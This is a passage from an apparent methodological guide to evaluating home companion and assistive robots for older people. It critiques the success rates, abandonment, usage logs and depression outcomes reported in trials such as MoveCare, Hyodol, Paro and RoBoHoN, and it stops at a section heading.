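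Participants in the home trial had to be over 65, live alone and independently, and have no cognitive impairment. Their flats could not have pets, rugs or stairs. The team selected 14 people, half in Milan and half in Badajoz, Spain. Luperto gives results for ten of them, whose average age was 75. Each had the robot for at least ten weeks between September 2019 and April 2020. The total for all ten was 132 robot-weeks.

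The robots drove 13.9 kilometres in about 488 hours of movement. They collided with no users and damaged no furniture, but they lost track of their position 455 times, which is about once every 30 metres, or every second day in each home. This problem was worst in places such as a dining room full of chair legs.

Luperto writes that the robot's own attempts to recover mostly failed and that it then had to ask the user for help, but he doesn't say how many times users rescued it. If "mostly" means just over half of the 455 losses, users rescued their robots about 230 times, or once every four days in each home. The users were fairly healthy and lived in flats chosen to suit the robot.

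The team made the robots drive slowly, keep to safe paths and stop when in doubt, because users cared most about not feeling threatened. This caution led to the good safety record, but also to the frequent rescues, because it made the robots more likely to get stuck. It was probably the right choice for these users, but it would be a poor one for someone who can't push a robot back to its charger, so a buyer needs to see both the safety record and the number of rescues.

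### What to divide by

The study counts 1,539 requested tasks, which were reminders, weight measurements or short questions. Of these, 1,130 succeeded, 177 failed and 232 were never carried out. The headline success rate of 86.5% is the share of attempted tasks that succeeded (1,130 ÷ 1,307). The success rate across all requests is 73.4%.

The study's results table includes the lower figure on a line labelled "Performed". A reader would take that label to mean the share of tasks the robot attempted, which was 85%, but the line gives successes divided by requests. Anyone judging a published trial should recalculate such figures from the raw counts.

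Measuring success by requests instead of attempts can reverse a home's ranking. In the home that Luperto calls ITA-4, the system requested 117 tasks. The robot completed 55, failed at one and did not carry out 61. Its success rate was the highest of the ten homes when measured by attempts (98%) but the lowest when measured by requests (47%).

Luperto treats a task that the robot did not carry out as a good outcome, because the system had recognised that conditions were unsuitable. This is fair when the user was out, which accounts for about 4.6% of requests. But about 7% went undone because the user had switched the system off or the internet connection had failed, and a user who is at home when the connection fails still misses the reminder.

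The ten homes are also not the whole trial. Luperto left out four participants:

- One in Spain dropped out, reporting that the system did not work properly. The team later traced this to a poor internet connection.
- Another in Spain had similar connection problems, and the robot could hardly move during the whole trial.
- A man of 92 in an assisted-living facility in Milan kept the system switched off throughout.
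- In another Milan assisted-living flat, the management turned the robot off when the COVID-19 lockdown began.

Three robots also broke down with faults in the motor control board and battery. Replacing each one took about two weeks, and the study does not count that time.

The table shows how these choices could affect the success rate. It assumes that the homes left out would each have had the average of 154 requests and no successes, and that the three broken robots were in the ten homes and would have had 70 requests between them during the repairs. The last three rows are therefore rough worst cases.

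| Tasks counted | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted tasks only | 1,130 ÷ 1,307 | 86.5% |
| All requests except when the user was out | 1,130 ÷ 1,469 | 77% |
| All requests | 1,130 ÷ 1,539 | 73.4% |
| All requests, plus those lost during repairs | 1,130 ÷ 1,609 | 70% |
| The same, plus the two homes with poor internet | 1,130 ÷ 1,917 | 59% |
| The same, plus all four homes left out | 1,130 ÷ 2,225 | 51% |

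Which row to use depends on the claim. If the claim covers only homes with a good connection, the team can leave out the two Spanish homes, but it should then test the connection before installing the robot instead of excluding homes afterwards. A city that hands out robots without checking connections should plan for something closer to 59% than 86.5%. The lockdown is not evidence about the robot. The 92-year-old man's case is not evidence about its reliability either, but a city would still have paid for a robot that stayed off.

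Even the total of 1,539 requests may be slightly off, because the system rescheduled tasks that the robot had not carried out and may have counted the same reminder on successive days.

### The midnight alarm

Early in the trial, a robot woke its user, a participant in Milan known as ITA-5, twice in one night. The system gave the robots no ordinary tasks at night but still sent them to answer calls for help, and at midnight a microphone in his flat wrongly detected a call.

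1. The robot left its charger to find him and ask whether he needed help.
2. He was in bed behind a closed door. The robot searched for about half an hour without reaching him.
3. On its way back, a half-closed door trapped it in a room, and it called out for assistance. This woke him.
4. He found the robot, cancelled the call for help and went back to bed, leaving the robot where it was.
5. Two hours later it was still stuck and its battery was almost flat, so it called out again. He got up and took it back to its charger.

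The team had tested the response to a false call, to a user the robot cannot reach and to events at night, but never all three together. Suppose a home has one false call a month, a third of them come at night, the bedroom door is closed half the time, and another door is in the way a quarter of the time. The combination then occurs about once every two years. The nine-day test would have had roughly a 1% chance of including it, whereas 132 robot-weeks would include about one case on average.

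The emergency function had also worked in testing. Luperto and colleagues staged ten calls in a flat at a Spanish care facility, and the robot reached the person every time, in 96 seconds on average. The only closed door was the bathroom's, and nobody was in there, so the test did not show whether the robot could reach someone behind a closed door.

In the morning the participant phoned the technicians. The monitoring system had stored every event, along with a snapshot of the whole system every 30 minutes, and could replay them on a map of the flat at up to 20 times normal speed. The team replayed the night and traced the trouble to the microphone. If the team had known only what he told them, that the robot woke him twice because it could not return to its dock, they would probably have looked for a fault in the docking or the battery.

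Among other safeguards against activity at night, the team changed the robot during the trial so that it switches itself off when its battery runs low at night, instead of calling out. This lets the user sleep, but the robot cannot come if he calls for help before morning. A fix like this belongs in the hazard table as a new entry.

The participant accepted the explanation and stayed in the trial, but his trust did not return at once. A few days later he reported that the robot was standing motionless in the middle of the room, and that he felt neither confident nor safe. He had been standing between it and its charger, according to the log. Later he suspected that it moved around while he was out. The technicians found that it had set off when he came home briefly and had stopped once he left again. At the end of the trial, he gave the top score on four of the five questions about feeling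 safe and comfortable with the robot.

The case supports Luperto's conclusion that remote supervision increased acceptance. However, every home was supervised, so there was no comparison group, and the ten people whose answers he reports don't include those who left. One of those who left might have stayed if the team had found the bad connection sooner. Explaining a fault before anyone has repaired it can also make people trust a robot more than they should. The technician should tell the user both what happened and whether it could happen again.

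### Does remote supervision spoil the test?

One could object that MoveCare was not an unsupervised deployment, since technicians could see the robots' status, log in and solve most problems remotely. On this view, the 73.4% applies to a robot with an expert on call, and a study of unsupervised use should have switched the monitoring off.

Staff supervision during a trial can be treated as part of the product, as a call centre is for a pendant alarm, but only if the provider has committed in writing to keep the same level of support. Monitoring is easy to cut once the trial is over. With that commitment, the trial tests the robot and its staff together, and its results apply to any buyer who gets the same staff, hours and response times.

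Even then, the people doing the monitoring may change. In Italy, researchers who had helped design the system ran the trial. In Spain, outside contractors ran it after a couple of briefing sessions and relied heavily on the monitoring tool. The robots completed 76% of requests in Italy and 71% in Spain. Ten homes are too few to tell whether the staff caused the difference, but the Spanish result is more relevant to a city, which will not have the designers on call.

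Supervision also led to changes in the robots. Luperto lists about 40 fixes, roughly four in five for problems that surfaced during the home trial. The 132 robot-weeks therefore cover a system that changed during the trial, and cannot by themselves support a claim about the finished version.

A team can estimate how much its own supervision adds to the robots' availability. For each remote rescue, it records how long the robot was out of action and estimates how long that would have lasted if nobody had been watching. If technicians make 90 remote rescues in the R2 trial's 3,600 robot-days, with the robot out of action for two hours each time, availability is 99.8%. If each robot had instead waited for a relative's weekly visit, availability would have been about 91%. The evaluator should publish both numbers.

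### Reporting the staff hours

Luperto does not report how many hours supervision took. This is typical. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, home trials have no standard way to report maintenance time, remote support or types of failure, which makes robots hard to compare. They suggest tracking remote resets, support tickets and support hours as part of the cost of ownership.

A useful unit is staff hours per 100 robot-days, with each kind of work listed separately. In the R2 trial, the hours might be:

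| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the robots' status | 30 minutes on each of 129 weekdays | 64 |
| Remote rescues | 90, at 20 minutes each | 30 |
| Home visits, including travel | 12, at 3 hours each | 36 |
| Total | | 130 |

That is 3.6 hours per 100 robot-days. At this rate, a city with 1,000 robots would need about 13,000 hours a year, or about eight full-time staff working 1,600 hours each. Checking status should take less time per robot in a large programme, but the time spent on rescues and visits grows with the number of robots. Counting only rescues and visits gives about four full-time staff, so the city should budget for four to eight.

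These hours cover weekdays only, but the MoveCare alarm went off at midnight. Having one person on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, more than five full-time jobs, whether there are 20 robots or 1,000. A trial gets this cover free if a researcher keeps a phone by the bed, but a buyer will have to pay for it.

The report should also state who did the work, because an hour from the engineer who wrote the software may achieve more than a day from someone at a helpline. Relatives' time should be listed separately, since payroll records don't include the time a daughter spends driving across town to restart a robot.

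## Measure use after the novelty wears off

A robot can go six months without a failure because its owner put it in a cupboard in week three. Besides counting faults and rescues, an evaluator has to find out whether anyone was using the robot and how use changed once it was no longer new.

Early use is a poor guide to long-term use because of the novelty effect, in which use or enthusiasm fades as the robot becomes familiar. At first people try every function, show the robot to visitors, and may feel they owe something to the researchers who brought it, as the Swedish Hobbit participants did. A three-week trial records a lot of this early behaviour and possibly little else.

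### Thirty households with a Roomba

Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009), in *Robots in the Wild*, gave a Roomba vacuuming robot to each of 30 households around Atlanta. They visited a week before delivery, on the day of delivery, and again after two weeks, two months and six months. One household left after the fourth visit, which makes 149 visits in all. From the same study, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010), in *Domestic Robot Ecology*, describe four stages of living with the robot:

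1. Pre-adoption. People form expectations. Asked to mark on a plan of their home where the robot would clean, every household marked the whole indoor area.
2. Adoption. People get a first impression. After about 15 minutes of use, the average overall rating rose from 4.58 to 5 out of 7, and emotional attachment from 3.92 to 4.42.
3. Adaptation. For about a month, people experiment and rearrange the home. They ran the robot more often than the floors needed, cut the tassels off rugs and gave it names. One family took it on holiday and ran it on a pool table.
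4. Use and retention. People settle into a routine or stop. Many now ran the robot only in certain rooms. The number of households that talked to it had fallen from 19 to 12, and hardly anyone still watched it for fun.

After the novelty wore off, people still had a reason to use a Roomba because their floors needed cleaning. A social robot that only provides company does no household task, so its use may fall further than a Roomba's.

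Even so, some households gave up. One man stopped after a few runs because he had to clear the floor each time. Another household liked the cleaning but gave up after five months of frequent breakdowns, so a two-month study would have counted it as a success. A third ticked 10 of the 11 activities on the team's checklist at two weeks and none at six months, not even cleaning. The team could record this because it kept visiting homes that had lost interest.

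### De Graaf's talking rabbit

De Graaf and colleagues placed 70 Karotz robots in homes. Karotz is a 30-centimetre plastic rabbit with movable ears and an internet connection. It read out news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and spoke random phrases. Twenty-one people also agreed to a series of interviews. In *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2018) used the interviews to examine six phases of acceptance. People hear about the robot and imagine having it (expectation), meet it (encounter), start to use it (adoption), fit it to their home (adaptation), use it routinely (integration) and come to see it as a personal object (identification). The phases can overlap or repeat, and people can drop out at any point.

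| Time | Phase | Interviews | Share of the original 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before arrival | Expectation | 21 | 100% |
| Day of arrival | Encounter | 21 | 100% |
| Two weeks after | Adoption | 18 | 86% |
| One month after | Adaptation | 17 | 81% |
| Two months after | Integration | 13 | 62% |
| Six months after | Identification | 7 | 33% |

Up to 14 of the 21 participants may therefore have stopped using the rabbit. The number could be lower, because some may have tired of the interviews but kept the robot. But de Graaf and colleagues write that the people who rejected the robot had left the study by the two-month interview. Ten of the 14 left after the first month, so a one-month trial would have missed most of them. The rabbit spoke no Dutch, so participants had to use it in English or German, which probably put some of them off.

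People's reasons for giving up a robot change over time. De Graaf and colleagues conclude that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over in the short term, and useful to keep them using it. *Living with robots*, De Graaf's doctoral thesis, similarly found that people's beliefs about being able to control the robot mattered most before they had it, and their attitudes towards it mattered more afterwards. An evaluator who asks in week two why people like the robot may learn little about why they will stop using it in month four.

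A robot may have less time to show a benefit to people with cognitive impairment. *Acceptance and Use of Innovative Assistive Technologies among People with Cognitive Impairment*, a systematic review, notes that people soon abandon a technology, or never adopt it, if they see no immediate advantage.

### Does familiarity raise the ratings?

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) reports results from questionnaires and interviews conducted at six points in the 70-robot study. People's ratings of the robot fell at first and rose later. The paper attributes the rise to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more as they get used to it.

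The same curve could appear if dissatisfied people dropped out. Suppose seven of 21 people always rate the robot 5 out of 7 and the other 14 always rate it 3. The average starts at 3.7. If the 14 leave, it rises to 5, although nobody has changed their rating. The early fall is harder to explain this way, because losing the least satisfied people pushes the average up. The fall was probably real, and perhaps larger than it looked.

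Interviews with the rabbit's owners raise the same difficulty. In the thesis, people who had not yet had a robot at home were more willing to accept one if they expected it to be less sociable. After six months, most of the remaining interviewees valued the rabbit's sociability more than its usefulness. They may have grown to like its sociability, or the people who disliked it may have dropped out.

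Some separate evidence supports the familiarity explanation. *Sharing a life with Harvey* studied a health-promotion robot installed in older people's homes and found that familiarity raised their ratings of its usefulness, intelligence and sociability. But each of the robot's three visits lasted only ten days, so we can infer little about month six. Both explanations are plausible, so unless the analysis followed the same people throughout, the published rise is weak evidence that a typical owner grows to like the robot.

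An evaluator can check why the average rating rose by separately plotting the ratings of people who stayed to the end. If their ratings rise, they have changed their minds. If only the overall average rises, it is because people who gave lower ratings left. People who leave should also give a final rating.

### Logs and people's own accounts

Users cannot supply a reliable record by themselves. Sung and colleagues asked households to keep a diary or take photographs each time they used the Roomba. Only one person in the first four households did so, and the team dropped the idea. By two months, people struggled to describe their use because they no longer noticed it. One woman said she kept track of the robot no more than she did her refrigerator. A diary would also tend to miss the homes that use the robot least.

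Logs have their own errors. Randall, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *More than just friends*, placed a Paro, the robotic seal, for one month with each of ten women aged 56 to 67 who had depression. A collar on the robot recorded light, sound and movement, and the team also interviewed the women every week. The two sources broadly agreed on who used Paro more and who used it less. They did not agree on how much:

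| Participant | Her own account | Share of the day the collar registered activity | The same in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4 | Under 20 minutes a day, or about an hour a week | 10.6% | 2.5 |
| P1 | At least 30 minutes on most days | 53.9% | 12.9 |
| P5 | At least four hours on most days | 90.8% | 21.8 |

A collar reading of nearly 22 hours of activity a day can't be time spent playing with a robotic seal. Randall and colleagues say that activity need not mean direct interaction, and six of the women watched television with Paro beside them, which probably accounts for some of it. The collar also had its own batteries, so it could register a noisy room when the seal was off. Its readings are useful for comparing weeks in the same home, but not for measuring minutes of use. Published tables need checking too. In this study's table, P1 and P6 have identical figures for morning, afternoon,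 evening and night but different daily totals, so one row probably contains a copying error.

Four of the ten women used Paro less as the month went on because they found it more predictable and less interesting. Several women wanted it to do more than keep them company, for example to remind them of appointments. Randall and colleagues conclude that companionship alone often does not sustain use at home, even among people who value it highly.

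In the interviews, several women also said they felt guilty when they did not pay Paro enough attention. One of them, P8, interacted with it often because it "looked lonely", but its cries wore her down until she stopped turning it on. Her sensor log from the early weeks would have looked like enthusiasm because it could not record her reasons for using the robot.

*Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) combined usage logs with older adults' own accounts, and also found that guilt affected use. Participants hosted robots for one to 12 months. Other things that encouraged or discouraged use were the robot's habit of starting interactions, its movement, its persona, and whether it met expectations. The debrief took place one month in, about when Sung and colleagues' households were finishing their experiments, so it could explain the early logs better than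 the late ones. In a longer trial, an evaluator should repeat the interview at about three and six months, and talk to people soon after their use changes.

### Keeping or returning Hyodol

Letting people choose whether to keep or return the robot is a simple test of whether they want it. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park gave Hyodol dolls to 41 older people in the north-eastern United States. Six returned them within a week. After four months, the other 35 could keep the doll free or give it back, and 24 kept it. That is 69% of those given the choice, but 59% of everyone who received a doll.

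People who returned the doll early mostly said they were too busy for it. After four months, the most common complaint was noise, which five of the 11 mentioned. One woman switched the doll off because she couldn't follow it and the television at once. Four were dissatisfied with the recorded messages, and three had health problems that made it hard to respond when the doll asked them to touch or pat it. People with such problems are among those the doll is meant to help, so a city should not attribute their returns simply to taste.

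Usability ratings hardly differed between people who kept the doll (4.7 out of 5) and those who returned it (4.3). One woman who returned it said there was nothing to learn because it was "too easy". She had adored it at first, until its repeated phrases reminded her that it was a robot. Answers to a question about overall use and satisfaction differed much more (4.6 against 2.4), though people who had just decided to return a doll were unlikely to rate it highly.

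The evidence is mixed on whether the doll suits isolated people. The 24 people who kept it had less contact with their children than the 11 who returned it, and nine of the 24 reported a diagnosis of depression, compared with none of the 11. But those who returned it were more likely to live alone. Lee and colleagues write that the people who kept the doll spent more hours alone each day, but their own table gives 13 hours for them and 19 for those who returned it.

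People may keep a doll they no longer use, because it cost nothing and can sit on a sofa for years as an ornament or a souvenir. *The robot that stayed*, a follow-up of families who still had a "retired" social robot at home, points to emotional attachment and symbolic meaning as reasons the robot lasted. An evaluator needs to ask both whether people want to keep the robot and when they last used it. The return date doesn't show when use stopped, because somebody who hands the doll back in month four may have switched it off in month one.

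### MoveCare with and without a robot

Most trials cannot show how much use is due to the robot, because every participant gets one. MoveCare allowed a comparison because only 14 of its 25 older participants received the Giraff-X robot. All 25 received the system's sensors, its smart scale, ball and pen, and an activity centre on a tablet or television (Luperto, Monroy and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Social Assistive Robots, IoT, Virtual Communities and Smart Objects*).

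In the trial's second round, the robot raised use of the smart devices and the activity centre but lowered ratings of the system. Several people without a robot used the system for the first few days and then stopped, though it could still send them reminders on the tablet. The median score on the System Usability Scale, where 68 or more counts as good, was 57.5 with the robot and 72.5 without it. People without the robot also felt more at ease with the system, while those with one complained that the robot was too big for their rooms and slow to respond. Whether an evaluator recommended the robot would therefore have depended on whether they measured only use or only ratings.

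People were not randomly assigned to the groups with and without a robot. Some agreed to take part only if they did not get one, and others went without because there were too few. People willing to live with a 1.7-metre robot may also have been keener on the project. The robot asked people to repeat measurements taken incorrectly, and each repeat may have counted as more use. Luperto and colleagues say that people with the robot kept using most functions throughout, but they exclude five participants whom they treat as outliers, four of them residents of an assisted-living facility.

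The trial also shows how people joining and leaving a study can distort an average. The median usability score rose from 47.5 in the first round to 65 in the second, partly because of repairs made between the rounds. But five people who asked to continue after the first round filled in the questionnaire only at the end of the second, so some of the most satisfied first-round users counted only towards the second round's score. The second round also overlapped with the COVID-19 lockdown, when use of the system rose sharply.

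### Use per home installed

Suppose a company installs 100 robots and reports after six months that its users still average 20 minutes a day, the same as in the first month. The figure can be true while most people have stopped:

| Month | Homes still active | Minutes a day in an active home | Minutes a day per home installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
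| 6 | 40 | 20 | 8 |

Use per home installed is the total use divided by the number of robots delivered, including those in cupboards or sent back. It has fallen by 60%. If the city pays $60 a month for each robot, it pays $150 a month for each home that uses one.

Average use among active homes can rise as people stop using the robot. Suppose that 50 homes start out using it for 30 minutes a day and another 50 for 10 minutes, and that 40 of the lighter users then stop. The average among the 60 homes still active rises from 20 minutes to nearly 27, although nobody uses the robot more than before. Averaged over all 100 homes where it was installed, use has fallen to 16 minutes.

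An average of eight minutes across 100 homes could come from 40 homes that used the robot for 20 minutes each or from four that used it for 200. The evaluator should therefore publish the share of homes still using the robot alongside the average use per installed home, and show how use is spread across homes.

Both figures depend on what counts as use. Only the person's own actions should count, such as speaking to the robot, touching it or answering it. Otherwise, an R2 that its owner had covered with a towel would still appear active four times a day, because it would keep speaking its reminders.

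### Time to abandonment

The evaluator also needs to know when people stop using the robot, but some homes' records end while it is still in use. For example, a user may move into a nursing home, or the trial may end before her robot has been there for six months. These homes are censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that the user had not abandoned the robot by the time the record ended. Counting them as successes or leaving them out would bias the result.

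The Kaplan–Meier method uses data from each home for as long as the evaluator could observe it. Each time a home stops using the robot, the evaluator divides the number of observed homes that carried on by the number that were using it just before, and multiplies the running total by the result. Suppose 20 homes receive a robot, and two stop using it in week 2, three in week 8 and two in week 20. One home is censored in week 5 and four more in week 12, meaning that observation ended while they were still using the robot.

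| Week | Homes in use and under observation | Stopped | Carried on | Estimated share still using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 18 ÷ 20 | 90% |
| 8 | 17 | 3 | 14 ÷ 17 | 74% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 8 ÷ 10 | 59% |

An estimated 59% of homes still use the robot after 26 weeks. Counting the five censored homes as still using it would give 65% (13 of 20), and leaving them out would give 53% (8 of 15). With so few homes, the 95% margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way.

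The method assumes that censored homes would have gone on like the others. That is reasonable when a trial ends on a planned date, but if someone complains about the robot and then stops answering the phone, the evaluator should count her as having abandoned it. Illness is less clear, because a woman who goes into hospital may have been losing interest for weeks. If all five censored homes had stopped, only 40% would still be using the robot, and the report should give that figure too. The Kaplan–Meier estimate also describes what would happen if nobody moved away or died, so a city that wants to know how many of its robots will be in use next year needs the share of all installed homes still using the robot.

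Evaluators should define abandonment before the trial starts. A workable rule is four weeks without use while the person was at home and the robot was working, with the last use as the date of abandonment. Two weeks is too short for light users, because someone who uses the robot on one day in seven, at random, has a 12% chance of not using it in any given fortnight, but only about a 1% chance of not using it in any given four weeks. The trial then has to collect four extra weeks of logs at the end, or it will miss everyone who stopped in the last month.

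### Settled routine or abandonment

Neither heavy nor light use is good in itself. Four 15-second reminders take one minute a day, which may be all a person needs. Two hours of conversation may mean that she enjoys the robot, that she has to repeat herself because it mishears her, or that she is coming to depend on it. In Randall and colleagues' study, the two women whose collars registered the most activity between midnight and six in the morning were also waking about five times a week. Their heavy night-time use may have been a sign of bad sleep, even if the seal comforted them. The claim should therefore state in advance how much use the benefit requires. For the R2, this might be a response to at least half the reminders each week, with no target for minutes.

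Use can also fall because people have found out what the robot is good for. Suppose two homes both drop from 14 uses a week to four by the third month. In one, all four uses are requests for the weather at breakfast, and the number stays at four for the next two months. In the other, the uses come at odd times and fall to two a week and then one, and the battery is twice left flat for days. The first home has a routine and the second is giving up, though their totals for month three are the same. One of the rabbit's owners, a man of 55 living alone, described the first pattern: "I basically do the same things at a certain time."

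A visitor can look for other signs of use. Sung and colleagues found that people forgot a Roomba they had stored out of sight, and that households kept its cleaning brush near their keys or kitchen appliances to remind themselves to look after it. A fully charged social robot on the breakfast table is probably part of the resident's day, while one behind the curtains probably isn't, even if she says she likes it. After a holiday or a repair, the visitor can also check whether she started using it again without being prompted.

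People may stop using a robot even after it has become part of their routine. Peek, Luijkx and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies*, studied older people living at home and found that their technology use naturally went through periods of both stability and change. Other people's influence, a competing way of doing the same thing or a change in personal needs could disrupt use. The evaluator should record such events beside the log and ask about them within a week or two, before the person forgets why she stopped. For example, a woman may have a good reason to ignore her robot if a nurse now brings her tablets every morning. The results should still count her as having abandoned the robot, but they should also include her reason, because it reflects her need for the robot more than the robot's quality.

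## Test whether benefits last and come from the robot

Someone can use a robot every day without benefiting from it. Whether they benefit matters for safety as well as for value, because a robot poses some risk for as long as it stays in the home, and only a benefit can justify that risk.

Suppose a city places 1,000 companion robots, and each year one user in 50, or 20 people, goes to hospital after tripping over the charging cable. Suppose the robots also ease depression in 300 users. If the relief lasts all year, users gain 3,600 months of better mood, or 180 for each hospital stay. If it lasts three months, they gain 900, or 45 for each stay, and they still risk tripping over the cable for the other nine months.

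The claim should therefore specify who benefits, on what measure, by how much more than similar people without a robot, and for how long. The most common measure in this research is the short Geriatric Depression Scale, which has 15 yes-or-no questions. Each answer that suggests depression adds one point. For example, a claim might be that, six months after installation, people who scored at least 5 at the start score two points lower than a comparison group.

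### Two studies of Hyodol

Lee, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Socially Assistive Humanoid Robots*, studied 180 isolated older people on low incomes in South Korea who received the Hyodol doll. Their depression and health-related quality of life had improved after three months, but neither improvement lasted to six months. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, studied 278 older people in rural and medically underserved areas. After about six months, their average depression score had fallen from 6.69 to 5.05, and their average score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale (20 to 80) had fallen from 44.0 to 41.3. They also reported taking their medicines more reliably.

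The abstract of the 2022 study doesn't mention a control group, dropouts or a funder, so a buyer who relies on it should ask about all three. Jung and colleagues had no control group. They chose participants from people who already had the doll at home and had agreed to remote mental healthcare, so the study probably missed people who had quickly sent the doll back. The project had a government grant and support from Hyodol's maker, which was also collaborating with the researchers' hospital. The researchers state that this did not influence the study.

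The effect of dropout is harder to judge. When someone had answered only one of the two questionnaires, the team used that score for both, which counts as no change. The team calls this conservative, and it is if those people stayed the same. But if some missed the second questionnaire because they had become worse, it hides their decline. The team does not report how many scores it copied. The average improvement was 2.4 points among the 170 participants in an analysis of the dolls' logs, but 1.64 among all 278. The other 108 must therefore have improved by only about half a point on average, perhaps because many of their scores were copies.

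The two results may not conflict. The 2022 study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Jung and colleagues cite a later comparison in which Hyodol reduced depression less during the pandemic than before it. Their own participants also had home-care visits and video interviews that included counselling. They answered the first questionnaire between December and March and the second between July and November, so any low mood caused by winter would have lifted even without the doll. The doll's software may also have changed between the studies. With only two measurements, a large gain at month three that had half worn off by month six would still look like a gain.

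Participants who started free conversations with the doll most often improved by 4.7 points, while those who did so least often improved by 1.0. Talking to Hyodol might help, but people might also talk more when they feel better, or those who talked most might have had higher scores to begin with and so more room to improve. Among the 14 participants diagnosed by clinicians with significant depressive symptoms, scores on the study's two depression scales did not change significantly, and the average on one of them went up. Fourteen people are too few to show that the doll does nothing for depression, but a company could not use this study to claim that the doll treats it.

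### Eighteen months with RoBoHoN

The longest home study with repeated measurements is *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*. It followed five women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone and had either mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Each had previously had a RoBoHoN for two to five months, then spent two months without it. The team reinstalled the robots in May 2021 and measured the women at the start and after 4, 8, 13 and 18 months. The table gives three of the five measurements.

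| Woman | Condition | Loneliness at 0, 4 and 18 months | Depression at 0, 4 and 18 months | Wished to keep the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, 87 | Late-onset psychosis | 51, 43, 48 | 6, 8, 11 | Yes |
| P2, 85 | Mild impairment, Parkinson's disease | 39, 44, 35 | 1, 0, 4 | Yes |
| P3, 90 | Mild impairment, Lewy bodies | 45, 29, 33 | 2, 2, 2 | Yes |
| P4, 85 | Late-onset psychosis | 47, 42, 45 | 2, 2, 3 | Yes |
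| P5, 86 | Mild impairment, Alzheimer's disease | 34, 22, 26 | 1, 0, 0 | No |

The women's scores did not improve consistently. Loneliness scores were lower at the end than at the start for all five women, but for three of them by only two to four points. P1's loneliness score had been 12 points lower at eight months before it rose again. Depression scores rose for three of the five women. On a scale of psychiatric symptoms, P1 improved from 43 to 37 while P4 worsened from 31 to 39. The starting scores may also have been unusually high, because the women had just spent two months without a robot they knew.

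The scores also don't match what the women wanted. P5 became much less lonely but gave up the robot because its conversation was repetitive. P1's depression score nearly doubled, but she wanted to keep the robot. Her clinicians attributed the increase to worsening kidney disease, and P2's score rose while she was having trouble with people at her day centre. Those explanations are plausible, but outside events can also explain improvements. P5's loneliness fell while she was going to day care more often and her family was visiting more.

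The women valued small, predictable things. P3 said good morning to the robot and it told her the date and the weather, which gave her day a rhythm. P4 said she could "forget about the bad things" while talking to it, and after it remarked on the heat, she kept a cooling pack beside it. P2 made it a cushion, though she sometimes felt watched. The most common complaint was slow, irrelevant or repetitive conversation. Scores on the System Usability Scale still ranged from 62.5 to 95, probably because the women found the robot easy to operate.

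P1 believed that an imaginary animal was persecuting her, and she sometimes blamed it for interfering when the robot answered badly or stopped speaking. She was also hard of hearing, which probably made misunderstandings more frequent. Neither of the two women with psychosis had delusions about the robot itself, but a network fault could seem to P1 like proof that the animal was persecuting her. The hazard table should therefore include the robot falling silent. A robot that loses its connection could say so in a stored sentence, and carers should know to check the router before discussing the animal.

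The other incident happened in January 2022, when the team replaced its customised robots with the ordinary commercial model. P4's new unit looked identical, but its count of days since first activation had reset, which confused her. The team recommends carrying over such counters and personal settings when a robot is replaced. The new units also provided no interaction logs, so for the last ten months the evidence of daily use comes from what the women and their families reported.

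### Scores that change by themselves

People who score unusually high on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, an effect known as regression to the mean. A person's score varies from month to month, so a programme that picks high scorers will catch many of them at a bad time. Suppose older people in a city average 6 on the depression scale with a standard deviation of 4, scores follow a bell curve, and two tests a few months apart have a correlation of 0.7. People who score 10 or more would average about 12.1. Their expected average on the next test would be 6 + 0.7 × (12.1 − 6) = 10.3. Even without a robot, they would improve by nearly two points on average, and almost half of them would score below 10.

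In Jung and colleagues' study, the number of people scoring 10 or more fell from 92 to 51. The reported odds ratio implies that 60 people dropped below 10 and 19 rose to 10 or more. Those 19 rises are a sign of how much scores vary anyway. If chance alone had changed the scores, similar numbers of people would have moved in each direction, so something else probably lowered them, whether the doll, the counselling or the summer. Regression to the mean would also have contributed if people had agreed to mental healthcare because they were feeling particularly low.

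A result from South Jeolla Province needs the same scrutiny. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Dogs Ease Loneliness* reports that the average depression score there fell from 7.34 to 2.74 after people received robot dogs, and that 32 of the 33 people at risk of depression returned to normal. A review of similar studies, *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026), found a mean fall of 1.3 points in the seven studies that used the 15-question scale and reported it properly. The fall in South Jeolla was about three and a half times as large. An evaluator would want to know who asked the questions, because someone who hopes to keep her robot dog may give cheerful answers to the official who brought it.

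Attention from researchers can also raise people's spirits. A trial brings participants visits, phone calls and questions about their sleep, which may be more conversation than they usually have. Participants also know whether they have a robot, and none of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used assessors who were unaware of who had one.

Scores for problems such as loneliness can also fail to improve because they were already low at the start, which is called a floor effect. In *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions* (Rebola and Malle, 2021), 19 people in independent and assisted living facilities received a robotic pet and answered the same survey three times over six months. They liked the pet throughout, but they had little depression or loneliness at the start and no less at the end. Rebola and Malle conclude that the pet helps such people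 maintain their well-being, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether it would have declined without the pet.

A floor effect may also have hidden a benefit in *A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2025). Eleven people received a RoBoHoN robot for 16 weeks, but two dropped out, one because the robot kept interrupting her video calls with her family. The other nine started out less lonely than the average older person in Japan, and none had clinically significant depression. The slight drops in their loneliness and depression scores were not statistically significant. Evaluators can avoid this problem by enrolling people with more room to improve, but this increases regression to the mean and makes a comparison group more necessary.

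### Results with a comparison group

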